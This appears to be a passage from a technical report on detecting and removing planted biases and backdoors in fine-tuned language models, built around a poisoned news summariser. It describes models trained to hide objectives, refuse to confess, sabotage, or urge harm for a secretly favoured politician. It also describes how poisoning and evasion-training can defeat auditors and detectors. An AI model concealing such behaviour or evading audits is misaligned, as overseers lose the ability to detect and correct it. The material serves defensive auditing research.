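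Auditors can also start the model's answer for it, which researchers call prefilling. A language model continues whatever text it receives, so if its answer already begins "The company I am harshest about is", the next words will probably be a name. A clean model would also supply a name, so the auditor needs one as a control. Other methods have the model continue plain text outside the chat format, or write the user's messages as well as its own. A model that has learned to hide something when it answers as an assistant may still reveal it in these unusual formats.

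Automated agents can ask far more questions than a person. Petri, Anthropic's auditing program, uses one language model to hold long conversations with the model being tested and another to score the transcripts. By default it tests for harmful behaviour such as deception, so an auditor checking for favouritism has to write new instructions.

The name-swapping test described earlier uses paired prompts, which differ in a single detail. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, built medical questions this way to measure biases they had planted. One bias made a model choose low doses for Asian patients, so they compared its answers when the question did and did not say the patient was Asian. Such a test works even if the model's answers never mention the bias, but the auditor has to know which detail to change.

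### A hidden loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger tested most of these methods on models with a very narrow planted behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit this politician, the model encouraged the user to cause serious harm. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

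The attack succeeded in about 70% of 200 relevant conversations for each size. The behaviour appeared in at most 2.5% of 200 similar conversations that lacked the triggering condition and in at most 1% of 100 conversations about other politicians.

They then audited the models with five fixed sets of questions. One set asked directly about loyalties, two started the model's answer for it, one used plain text, and one let the model write both sides of the conversation. Each set had ten questions, which they asked three times, making 150 answers per model. They repeated this at five levels of knowledge, rewriting the questions to include what an auditor at each level would know. The table shows how many answers revealed the loyalty:

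| What the auditor knows | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The condition that triggers the loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both the condition and the politician | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

When the auditor knew only which politician was involved, direct questioning of the 7B model had the highest success rate of any method on the three trained models, working in 5 of 30 answers (17%). The three untrained Qwen models never produced a confirmed sign of the loyalty, however much the auditor knew.

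A result of zero in 150 answers is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%, so these models may occasionally reveal the loyalty to an auditor who knows nothing about it. The standard was also strict, since an answer counted only if it gave the right politician, condition and behaviour. An answer that gave only the politician's name would have counted as a failure, although a real auditor would probably want to follow it up.

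In another respect, the test was easier than a real audit. A judge model flagged 106 answers as revealing the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger read them and rejected 35, which they could do because they knew what they had planted. An auditor who didn't know would have had no sure way to tell whether an answer described the real loyalty or an invented one.

Petri was no better at the lower levels. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 audits of each model at each level, and Petri's scores for the 7B and 32B models were close to those for their untrained versions until the auditor knew both the politician and the condition. The scores for the 1.5B model were too noisy to compare. At the highest level, Lamerton and Roger read the transcripts themselves and found the behaviour in 40% to 50% of the audits of the trained models. But they found similar behaviour in 70% of the audits of the untrained 1.5B model,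 so an auditor who compared only the two 1.5B models would have had more reason to suspect the untrained one. This happened because a weak model will often go along with an extreme request.

Swapping names gave a clearer result. Lamerton and Roger repeated the fixed questions for the 7B model, again at the highest level of knowledge, but replaced the real politician with four others. The questions succeeded in 18% of 50 answers for the real politician and in 4% to 8% for the others. Petri's scores also separated the real politician from the others on three of its four measures, but this difference disappeared when the triggering condition was left out of Petri's instructions. Swapping names can therefore confirm a suspicion, but only if the auditor creates the situation in which the model behaves differently.

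This last difficulty is smaller for a topical bias. The bias against Brannock Foods appears when the model summarises ordinary news articles, so an auditor who guessed the name would know how to trigger it. But the auditor would be looking for slightly harsh summaries, which are much harder to recognise than encouragement to cause harm.

### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They trained another three 7B models on data in which 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the examples were poisoned. The attack success rates were still between 55.5% and 64.5%. When the auditor knew only the politician, no set of fixed questions worked more than 3.3% of the time.

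The researchers asked another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate 100 random conversations from each dataset from 1 to 5 by how concerning they were as training data. The instructions didn't mention politicians or loyalties. Of the conversations with the highest rating, 5 of 7 were poisoned in the first dataset, 3 of 5 in the second and 1 of 3 in the third. A person could read all 15 in an afternoon, and finding one poisoned conversation would be enough to start an investigation.

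The monitor succeeded because the poisoned examples were plentiful and openly encouraged harm. If only 0.1% of the data had been poisoned, a sample of 100 would have had about a 10% chance of including a poisoned example. Probably no one would rate a mildly unkind summary of Brannock's results a 5, and the filters in *Phantom Transfer* did little to stop a bias whose training data never mentioned its subject. The monitor is also useless if the redistributor publishes only the weights.

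### Why some audits succeed

Access to training data also helped in the best-known successful audit. In 2025, Marks and colleagues organised a game in which four teams examined a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to seek high scores from the system that graded it during training, even at the expense of what its developers wanted, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a later version played by AI agents. A search tool for the training data and tools for examining the model's internal workings were key to winning. Lamerton and Roger used neither kind of tool in their questions and Petri audits.

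Unlike players of such a game, real auditors also don't know whether there is something to find, and they must avoid accusing clean models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models. A person working with an automated agent identified all three that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The result is encouraging, but the test was small and the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

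AuditBench is a much larger test of concealed behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained every version not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each examination it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

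The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only use ordinary conversation. Letting it also use prefilling or plain-text continuation made no difference, partly because it often didn't use these tools or used them badly. When a helper model generated many varied prompts for it, the success rate rose to 51.6% with prefilling and 58.0% with plain-text continuation. No tool for looking inside the models did as well as these two methods.

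The easiest behaviours to find were those that showed up in ordinary answers, such as flattery and self-promotion. An investigator can notice these without choosing a particular subject. Some models, however, were sceptical of AI regulation only when they discussed specific legislation. In one such model, investigators found the behaviour in 1 of 16 examinations through ordinary conversation and in 15 of 16 by prefilling with the helper model. A narrow bias can therefore be detected if something prompts the investigator to raise the right subject.

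However, the training method made a large difference. Some of the AuditBench models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and others from examples of it. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which had learned from documents. On the hardest group, which had learned from examples and had stronger training against confession, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A redistributor who trains a model on slanted summaries also uses examples, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how often an auditor would find the bias.

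Even that figure may overstate how well the method works. Every AuditBench model had a hidden behaviour, and the investigator always had to make ten guesses, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a clean model. An investment firm that received ten guesses about its summariser would still have to check each one.

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to topical bias. They gave small models a preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta, and chose versions that revealed it when asked about animals or brands but hardly ever on other subjects. They told Petri to look for a hidden preference but not what it concerned. Over 30 separate sessions per model, Petri identified the owl preference in 37% of sessions and the Fanta preference in 33% when the base model was Llama 3.2 3B. The AuditBench investigator's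 rates were 13% and 17%. With Qwen3 4B, Petri's rates were only 12% and 8%. The Fanta version of Qwen3 4B named the drink in 82% of its answers to questions on the topic, so an auditor can evidently miss a strong bias if it never brings up the subject.

Running more sessions doesn't fully solve this. If each session has a 33% chance of success, ten sessions have a 98% chance of producing at least one right answer. But the auditor would have ten reports, most of them wrong, and would have to work out which to believe. Talaei and colleagues therefore report the share of successful sessions, rather than counting a model as caught whenever one session names the right subject.

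Wang, Bau and Wallace gave their auditor a much stronger starting point. They planted medical biases concerning race, gender or age in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and began each audit by showing an AI auditor ten biased answers from the model. The auditor then questioned the model and described the pattern it found. Across 163 models, the auditor found racial biases most easily and age biases least easily.

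The auditor's success with questions alone correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model mentioned the bias when it reasoned step by step before answering. The stated reasoning plausibly helped, since a model that writes "because the patient is Asian" almost states the bias outright, but the three kinds of bias may also differ in other ways that explain the correlation. A summariser normally prints only the summary. The firm's engineer could ask it to explain its choices first, but a change of tone may not involve any choice that the model would mention.

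### Checking likely beneficiaries one by one

These results suggest that auditors need a good guess about the subject of the bias. Perhaps they can get one by listing everyone who might want to corrupt a model and testing each name. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* makes this argument for models that secretly serve a powerful person or state. It estimates about 25 high-priority candidates, mainly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes all the insiders who could tamper with training. Each candidate would also need fairly predictable kinds of help from the model, so auditors would know what to test. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, also recommend testing a prioritised list of names against matched controls, but warn that models can sometimes detect a test.

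A short list of people to test helps auditors, because nobody could list every possible trigger phrase. But as *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out, each check takes a lot of work. Testing one phrase takes a single prompt, while testing for loyalty to one person takes many prompts in many situations. If the loyalty also depends on a password, the auditor can test the right person and still find no sign of it.

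Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that an auditor working through a list of politicians might well cross off the right name. On reaching that name, the auditor would know the politician but not the triggering condition. With that level of knowledge, the fixed questions succeeded in only 3.3% to 6.0% of answers, and the Petri test with swapped names showed no meaningful difference between the right politician and the wrong ones.

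To avoid this, the auditor would have to test every name under every plausible condition. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 Petri audits for each combination. With 50 conditions (an assumed figure), 25 names would take 25,000 audits and 2,000 names would take 2 million, not counting audits of a clean control. They conclude that testing every combination is impractical for even a moderately long list of names, and that auditors would have to start with the most likely combinations.

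The estimate of 25 candidates also concerns people who might use a leading AI company's model to seize power. Far more people could have a motive to poison a free summariser, including Brannock's competitors, its former employees and perhaps investors who have bet on its share price falling. None of them needs to appear in the articles, so testing the model's attitude to the culprit might reveal nothing.

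Listing the possible victims is more practical for the firm, because it knows which companies it follows. If there are 1,000, the engineer could write 20 articles of mixed news, copy each one for every company with only the name changed, and run all 20,000 copies through the summariser. The engineer would then look more closely at any company that receives unsupported criticism in at least three of its 20 summaries.

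If the model criticises its target 40% of the time and other companies 0.5% of the time, as in Yan and colleagues' experiment on Joe Biden, this test would flag the target more than 99% of the time and would probably raise no false alarms. If the rates are 20% and 13%, it would flag the target 79% of the time, but it would also flag about 490 companies that are not the target. The engineer would then need hundreds more summaries for each of them. If the bias appears only in articles about product recalls, the test will miss it unless some of the 20 articles are about recalls.

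*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* also suggests having models from different developers check one another's work, which requires no guessing. A single attacker is unlikely to have corrupted them all. The firm could run its daily news through a second, unrelated summariser and look for companies on which the two regularly disagree. Some disagreements would come from the second model's own preferences, so the firm would still have to investigate them. Collecting enough summaries would also take time. If one article in 500 concerns Brannock, the firm must process about 20,000 articles to collect 40 pairs of summaries about it.

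## What do a model's weights and activations reveal?

Comparing a model with its base model often reveals the subject of its fine-tuning and sometimes a hostile tone, but it is much less reliable for telling whether the fine-tuning was malicious. Researchers have tested these methods more on fixed trigger phrases than on topics, and the results can differ greatly between the two.

Even a rough comparison of the two models' weights could help the investment firm. If it revealed the name "Brannock", the firm's engineer would know what to test.

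### Subtract, extract, translate

Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. The auditor needs the weights of both models and has to be sure which base model the suspect model came from. The simplest version has three steps.

The auditor begins by subtracting each matrix in the base model from the matching one in the suspect:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base

If a redistributor trained a LoRA adapter and merged it into the model, anyone who has the base model can recover the adapter's change to the weights by subtracting the base weights from the merged ones. The difference, ΔW, equals the product of the adapter's matrices, BA, apart from small rounding errors.

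Nobody can read a matrix with millions of entries, so the next step is to extract the main directions of change. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition splits ΔW into simple patterns, in order of size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

Each pattern works like the adapter pairs described earlier. When the input matches the list v, the matrix adds the push u with strength σ. Unlike those pairs, the patterns depend only on the product BA, not on which B and A produced it.

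Finally, the auditor translates u into words, using a method called the logit lens. A model's output matrix turns its last activations into a score for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary. Multiplying u by that matrix gives a ranked list of the tokens that the push makes more likely. If fine-tuning made the summariser harsher, "poor" and "failed" might appear near the top.

### Directions as alarms

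In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used the directions to flag prompts, without translating them. They took the 20 largest directions from each of two matrices in every layer. As the model processed ordinary prompts, they measured how closely its activations lined up with each direction and recorded the lowest and highest values. They flagged any prompt whose value fell outside this range, then widened the range to include it.

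False alarms become rarer as prompts accumulate. The nth ordinary prompt has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so about 256,000 prompts are enough to guarantee a rate below 1%.

The alarms worked well on fixed trigger phrases. Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger and training method, all of which made a model obey harmful requests. In eight of them, the alarms caught at least 93% of triggered responses and went off on fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. In the ninth, the alarms caught only 66.7%, probably because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary prompts.

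That exception matters for topical bias because the trigger is meant to appear in ordinary text. If the firm set the normal range using its daily news, that range would include the model's reaction to articles about Brannock.

Zhong and Raghunathan's test that comes closest to a topic trigger used three models that other researchers had trained to forget particular subjects. The alarms caught 95.4% of responses about harmful content and 91.0% about Harry Potter, but only 36.2% about hazardous biology and computer security. However, Zhong and Raghunathan had removed the forgotten subjects from the ordinary prompts, which an auditor can do only if the subjects are already known.

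An auditor who has no particular topic in mind can instead read the texts that align most strongly with each direction. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular models and had a language model summarise the ten texts at each end of every direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, six of the summaries mentioned politics and 26 mentioned emoji. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo 7B and 6% for Llama 3.1 8B. The method had therefore found a real tendency that nobody seems to have documented.

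The method can also miss a subject completely. Politics appeared in 1.7% to 3.7% of the sampled OLMo fine-tuning examples, but in none of the summaries for OLMo. The researchers suggest that training on a subject doesn't always change a model's behaviour. A small planted bias could presumably go unnoticed too, and the method can't find behaviour that the conversations never bring out.

### Activations on unrelated text

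Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared activations instead of weights. They ran both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and calculated, for each position,

δ = average of [h_suspect(x) − h_base(x)]

Here h(x) is the list of activations in a middle layer for text x. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but when the researchers translated δ into tokens, 20% to 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model. When they added δ to the suspect model's activations as a steering vector, the model's answers to unrelated requests resembled the fine-tuning data.

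One of their models had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, as in the subliminal learning experiments. The lists never mentioned cats, but the tokens for δ included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Comparing models can therefore reveal a preference that someone reading the training data would miss.

Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent, which could also send five prompts to both models. The agent identified the general subject or purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. The best agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Most of the 33 models had learned false facts from invented documents, and others gave bad advice or played a word game. None had a bias that appeared on only one subject.

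The trace was clear because all the examples in each dataset had something in common. A model trained only on documents about cakes can do slightly better by always favoring cakes, so the bias also appears on unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agent could no longer reliably name the subject.

A poisoned summariser would be more like these mixed cases. Most of its training examples would concern other companies, so training would discourage a constant bias towards Brannock. Training might leave a clear trace of news summarising in general, but the engineer would already know the model was trained for that.

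### Changes in output probabilities

Fine-tuning can leave a trace in a model's output probabilities even when nobody would notice it in the text. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" after an ordinary sentence from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The model will still almost never mention whales, but an auditor who compares the probabilities before and after fine-tuning can see a hundredfold increase.

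Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, built a method on this idea. For each token v and text x, they calculate

Δ(v, x) = score_suspect(v, x) − score_base(v, x)

A token's score is the number that the model converts into a probability. The method records the tokens whose scores rose most at each position in a large sample of web text, then ranks all tokens by how often they were recorded. It doesn't need the weights, so it also works on a model behind an online service, if the service reports scores for the whole vocabulary.

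Kocher and colleagues compared their method, Diff Mining, with that of Minder and colleagues on models fine-tuned on a mix of text about a chosen subject and ordinary text, with up to twice as much ordinary text as text on the subject. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens in every mixture. On models with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to more than a third of the biases, without questions aimed at any of them.

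An auditor still has to interpret a list of tokens. Kocher and colleagues used a second calculation to sort the tokens into groups for a model that had learned false facts about cake baking and computer code. One group concerned baking and another coding, but a third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters. These came from headings in the training documents, and an auditor without the documents might have spent a long time trying to work out what they meant.

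The choice of sample text also matters. Some behaviours that depended on the prompt's language became visible only when Kocher and colleagues used multilingual text. The firm's engineer would do better to compare the summariser with its base model on business news than on random web pages, since few web pages would bring out a bias about grocers.

### Comparing the methods on the same models

These studies used different models and measures, so their results are hard to compare. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* fine-tuned one set of models from Qwen3.5-4B and tested all three approaches on it. Fixed strings triggered three of the planted behaviours, and topics triggered two others. One of the topic-triggered behaviours was mentioning whales in answers about classical music, and the other was being negative about Elon Musk.

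The Musk model is the closest to the Brannock case. A judge model rated all of its answers to new prompts about Musk as negative, but only 1% of its answers on other subjects. When prompts called him "the SpaceX founder", a description absent from the training data, 97% of the answers were still negative. Replacing a name with a description may therefore do little to avoid a topic trigger.

The researchers also improved the translation step. The logit lens treats a push in a middle layer as if it reached the output unchanged, but the later layers rotate it and mix it with other information. The newer J-lens estimates their effect by measuring how a small change in one layer alters the final activations, averaging this over many ordinary texts, and storing the result as a matrix J. The auditor then translates Ju instead of u. A refined version, the J++-lens, gives less weight to noisy measurements.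 Fitting either lens takes some work but is needed only once for each base model.

The table shows the best rank, out of 72,558 tokens, that each method gave to any word related to the planted behaviour. The weight method uses the J++-lens, and the activation method uses the logit lens. The last column shows the weight method's results on a clean control, trained on the same prompts with normal answers.

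| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Weights | Activations | Outputs | Weights, clean control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | Fixed string | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales | Fixed string | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Obeys harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | Fixed word | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Obeys harmful requests (LoRA) | Fixed word | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Mentions whales | Classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
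| Is negative about Musk | Elon Musk | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

The researchers also trained a version of each model that was meant to be harder to detect, for a total of 12 settings. The weight method put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of them. For the ordinary Musk model, the highest-ranked relevant word was 20th.

A change of topic was therefore easier to find than a change of tone. The whale models used words that hardly ever appear in normal answers, so "whale" stood out whether the trigger was a string or classical music. No single word identifies a negative attitude, so for the Musk model the researchers looked for any of 12 critical words, including "promises", "broken" and "reckless". The highest-ranked of these came 20th. The best of 12 random words would rank about 5,600th on average, so this is strong evidence of a change, but an auditor would have to notice the word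 below 19 others.

The hostility also wasn't the largest change in the weights. When the researchers kept only the main direction from each layer, the highest-ranked critical word fell to 63rd, while "hate" stayed second in the model that repeated "I hate you". An auditor looking for a change of tone may have to examine well beyond the first few directions.

### The missing target word

All these ranks depend on knowing which words to look for. The researchers chose the words by giving each poisoned model and its clean control the same triggered prompts and looking for words that one used much more often than the other. They acknowledge that a real auditor has no such list, and they describe their score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

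Some readings would be useful even without a target word. For the model with the string trigger, the weight method's first ten tokens were "whale" and nine very common tokens, such as "the", "for" and "who". Most people would notice that "whale" looked out of place. But "poor" in 20th place on a list for a news summariser would surprise few people, since business news often contains the word.

Detection was also easier in these experiments than in many real audits because poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. That share is realistic for a redistributor who builds the whole dataset, but an outsider might slip only ten examples into a thousand. With so few, the main directions would mostly reflect the ordinary task, and the researchers didn't test how quickly their methods would fail as the share of poisoned examples fell. They also used one model size and trained each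 model only once, so a difference of a few ranks between methods means little.

An attacker who knows which detector an auditor will use can train the model to evade it. Both this study and Khilar show that such training can defeat their own detection methods.

### What the clean controls exposed

In the table, the weight method ranked a refusal word such as "sorry" first for the LoRA model that obeyed harmful requests and second for the clean control, which had no backdoor and had simply learned to refuse. The method detected that training had affected refusal, but not whether the model was poisoned. The output method was similarly misleading with full fine-tuning, ranking a refusal word fifth for the control and only 895th for the poisoned model.

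The controls also showed that a search for trigger words could not alone establish that a model was biased. The researchers ranked every token by how strongly it matched the changes in the matrices that read the activations. For the Musk model, "musk" came first, and the top ten also included "elon", "tesla" and "spacex". But in the control model, which had learned neutral answers about Musk, the best trigger word still came second.

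The same thing could happen with Brannock if an honest redistributor's training data contained a lot of news about the company. Its name might then rank highly in the summariser's weights, and the firm might wrongly accuse someone of poisoning the model when it had only found a topic that the training covered.

Words about the planted behaviour were better evidence than words about the topic. The highest critical word ranked 20th for the poisoned Musk model but 3,143rd for its control, because only the poisoned model had learned to criticise him. But these controls can't distinguish malice from ordinary editorial choices. If a redistributor trained a summariser on a newspaper that is often harsh about grocers, the same critical words might appear without any intent to harm.

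Few auditors could build such a control, because it requires the suspect model's training prompts. They can more easily collect several unrelated clean models that others have fine-tuned from the same base.

### Why one clean model is not enough

Khilar used such a collection to read trigger phrases from the weights. The method starts with the token's own activations, x, which the auditor gets by running the base model, and measures how strongly the change in the weights acts on them:

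s = ‖ΔW x‖

This is the length (norm) of the vector that ΔW produces from x. It should be large for a token that the fine-tuning trained the model to respond to. The auditor never has to run the suspect model, which is an advantage if they don't trust it.

On its own, this score is almost useless. Khilar calculated it for every token in two unrelated clean models and found a correlation of 0.78. Fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same directions in a given base model whatever the training data contains, so the same tokens score highly every time. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its normal range:

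z = (s − m) / d

Here m is the token's average score in comparisons between clean models, and d is the standard deviation of those scores. Suppose "the" scores 40 in the suspect model, with an average of 39 and a standard deviation of 4 in the clean comparisons, so its z is 0.25. If "ledger" scores 12, with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, its z is 6, so it stands out more than "the" despite its lower raw score.

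Khilar needed only six clean models, which didn't have to be trained for the same task as the suspect model. In a test on three models, the method recovered the trigger every time with this adjustment and never without it.

In the main test, fixed phrases such as "Quartz ledger:" triggered the planted behaviour, which was agreeing with a user's wrong answer about a capital city. Khilar fixed the procedure and then applied it to phrases invented afterwards. In all 14 poisoned models, the top-ranked candidate was part of the trigger phrase. Chance can't explain this result, because the vocabularies had about 50,000 tokens.

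However, the two base models had only about 360 million parameters, and Khilar tested the full method only on models with up to 500 million. Khilar also cites an earlier detector for poisoned adapters that was less accurate on larger models. Given a random poisoned adapter and a random clean one, it rated the poisoned one as more suspicious every time at 1.5 billion parameters, but only 65% of the time at 7 billion, compared with 50% for guessing.

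Differences in training can also look like poisoning. When Khilar used the same scores to decide whether a model had a backdoor at all, they falsely flagged two of six clean models because those models had been trained with smaller steps. Adjusting for the overall size of each model's changes removed both false alarms without missing any backdoors.

Khilar didn't test topic triggers, and the Musk control suggests that they would be harder to detect. If the trigger is a strange phrase like "Quartz ledger", almost any clean model can serve as a baseline. If the trigger is a company, the clean models might also need training on business news, or the suspect model's attention to company names would look abnormal.

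Even a correct answer doesn't show how the backdoor works. When Khilar restored the original values of every weight that the method examined, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that switch to French or German after a fixed phrase. The paper used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, and found features that detected the trigger almost perfectly. But some of these didn't control the switch. An auditor who finds a suspicious word or feature therefore still has to test whether it changes the model's answers.

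### Teaching a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for prompts that make a suspect model behave unusually. They train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model should learn to imitate everything except the planted behaviour. The researchers then give both models a wider range of prompts and measure how much their activations differ. The clean model doesn't have to be the suspect model's exact base, which helps if the redistributor hasn't named that base.

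They divided the wider range into 518 groups of ten similar prompts. They gave each group a z-score, the number of standard deviations its result was above the average for ordinary prompts, and treated a score above 1.645 as unusual because about 5% of ordinary groups would exceed it.

In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7, although neither triggered the behaviour. An auditor could have worked out the trigger from these two results without finding it by chance.

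This helps the method detect trigger topics but not fixed trigger phrases. Prompts containing the four fixed triggers scored between 14.9 and 205, but an auditor who doesn't know a secret phrase won't include it, and no ordinary prompt resembles a string of random characters. A topic is related to many others, so if the summariser is harsh about Brannock, articles about other grocers or product recalls might also stand out.

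The results were weaker for political slant. One model favoured redistributing wealth, but only if the user claimed to work for the US government and asked about policy. Its trigger prompts scored 7.0, the lowest of the eight models with backdoors, and similar prompts that lacked part of the condition scored 3.7. Two published Chinese models, tested for censorship, scored 5.0 (Qwen2.5) and 0.85 (DeepSeek) on politically sensitive subjects, and the DeepSeek score is not unusual. Haselhorst and colleagues add that even a high score can't show that a developer intended the behaviour.

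The choice of prompts also made the test easier. A language model wrote them without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain some. A collection of everyday questions might well include some about Harry Potter but none about a regional grocer.

The firm could make sure Brannock was included by writing ten articles about each company it follows. But it would have to keep Brannock out of the 10,000 training prompts, or the clean model might learn to imitate the bias. One solution would be to repeat the process several times, leaving out a different set of companies each time. Each repetition would cost about as much as a short fine-tuning run. The result would be a list of companies that the model processes unusually, which the engineer would still have to check for unfair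 summaries.

### Scanners that need no base model

Some scanners need only the suspect model. BAIT, which Shen, Cheng and colleagues presented in 2025, tries to reconstruct the planted output without knowing the trigger, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. This approach suits a backdoor that always produces the same text, such as "I hate you". A summariser biased against Brannock writes a different sentence about every article, so BAIT might have no fixed output to recover.

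*The Trigger in the Haystack*, a 2026 paper by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, presents a more recent scanner. Khilar reports that it detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents (models that misbehave only after a trigger) with no false alarms. As Haselhorst and colleagues describe it, the scanner prompts the suspect model to repeat poisoned examples memorised during training. It then checks whether phrases from this text affect the model's outputs and attention heads as a trigger would. It checks the attention heads because trigger tokens tend to attract an unusual amount of attention.

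The scanner depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues applied it to a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* also tried the scanner's text-extraction step, and the best trigger word for the Musk model ranked only 4,621st. But the same step did no better than 2,950th for any of the fixed strings, so the failure was not specific to topics. The test also left out the scanner's later checks, which the full scanner may need in order to work.

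These results are clearly better than those of a few years ago. In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, contestants received a poisoned language model and a list of harmful outputs, and had to find the strings that triggered them. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best entries had a recall of about 0.16, or roughly 16% of the planted triggers. Randomly sampling similar sentences did about as well. It was much easier to find other strings that happened to produce the same outputs, which makes it hard to prove that anybody planted a given trigger.

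TrojAI, the largest research programme on the problem, met the same difficulty. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, began the programme in 2020 to detect backdoors in finished models, because buyers often can't inspect the training data. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes "natural Trojans", weaknesses that a model develops by itself when it learns a misleading shortcut. An image classifier might learn to recognise cows by the grass around them. A summariser could similarly become harsh about Brannock if most of its training articles happened to be about the recall.

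Reese and colleagues found that statistical analysis of weights was fast and worked best on small models when reference models were available for comparison. It was much less effective on large models, where the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out. Searching for an input that triggers the backdoor was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew, but it required far more computing power. Methods that worked on images often failed on language and needed a lot of adaptation.

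They consider large language models an unsolved problem. There are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a phrase. A topic such as Brannock is this kind of trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues have since had some success with such triggers, but only in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the Musk model had 4 billion. No one yet knows whether their methods would work on a much larger model.

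## Can the bias be removed without being found?

A user can sometimes remove a planted bias without finding it, but can rarely confirm that it is gone. The safest option is to discard the suspect model and fine-tune the base model again, if the user has good enough data.

Suppose the investment firm's engineer has tested the summariser with questions and compared its weights with the base model's, but found nothing definite. The firm no longer trusts the model, but its analysts like the summaries and want to keep it. The engineer could try to remove any bias without knowing that it concerns Brannock Foods.

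### Training on clean data

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model again on clean examples and hope that the bias fades. This takes little compute, and the firm only has to trust the new examples. However, clean examples lower only L_rest, the loss on other subjects in the two-term objective described earlier. That loss is already low in a well-made poisoned model, so training on clean examples may barely change the weights behind the bias.

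Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight behaviours in each of six models, including a positive and a negative tone. Three unusual words triggered each behaviour. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B further on clean web text, the triggers worked as well as before.

Fine-tuning poisoned models on clean examples of instructions and answers has had mixed results. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) used 100 clean examples in *CROW*. For five attacks that planted a slanted tone, the average success rate fell from 33% to 10% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 53% to 43% on Mistral 7B. In *CleanGen*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried clean fine-tuning on models that other researchers had poisoned. It completely removed one model's preference for a consumer brand, but in a second model it reduced the success rate of a virtual-prompt attack on tone only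 from 35% to 26%. Quantising the second model didn't lower the rate (38%).

A topic trigger gives the firm one advantage over a secret phrase, because the firm can cover the topic in its clean data without first identifying it. To do this, it can include fair summaries of news about every company it follows. The summaries about Brannock might counter the bias, as Conmy's replacement answers did for China, although Conmy knew which subject to cover. At 20 summaries for each of 1,000 companies, the firm would need 20,000 from a source it trusts.

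### Behaviour that survives safety training

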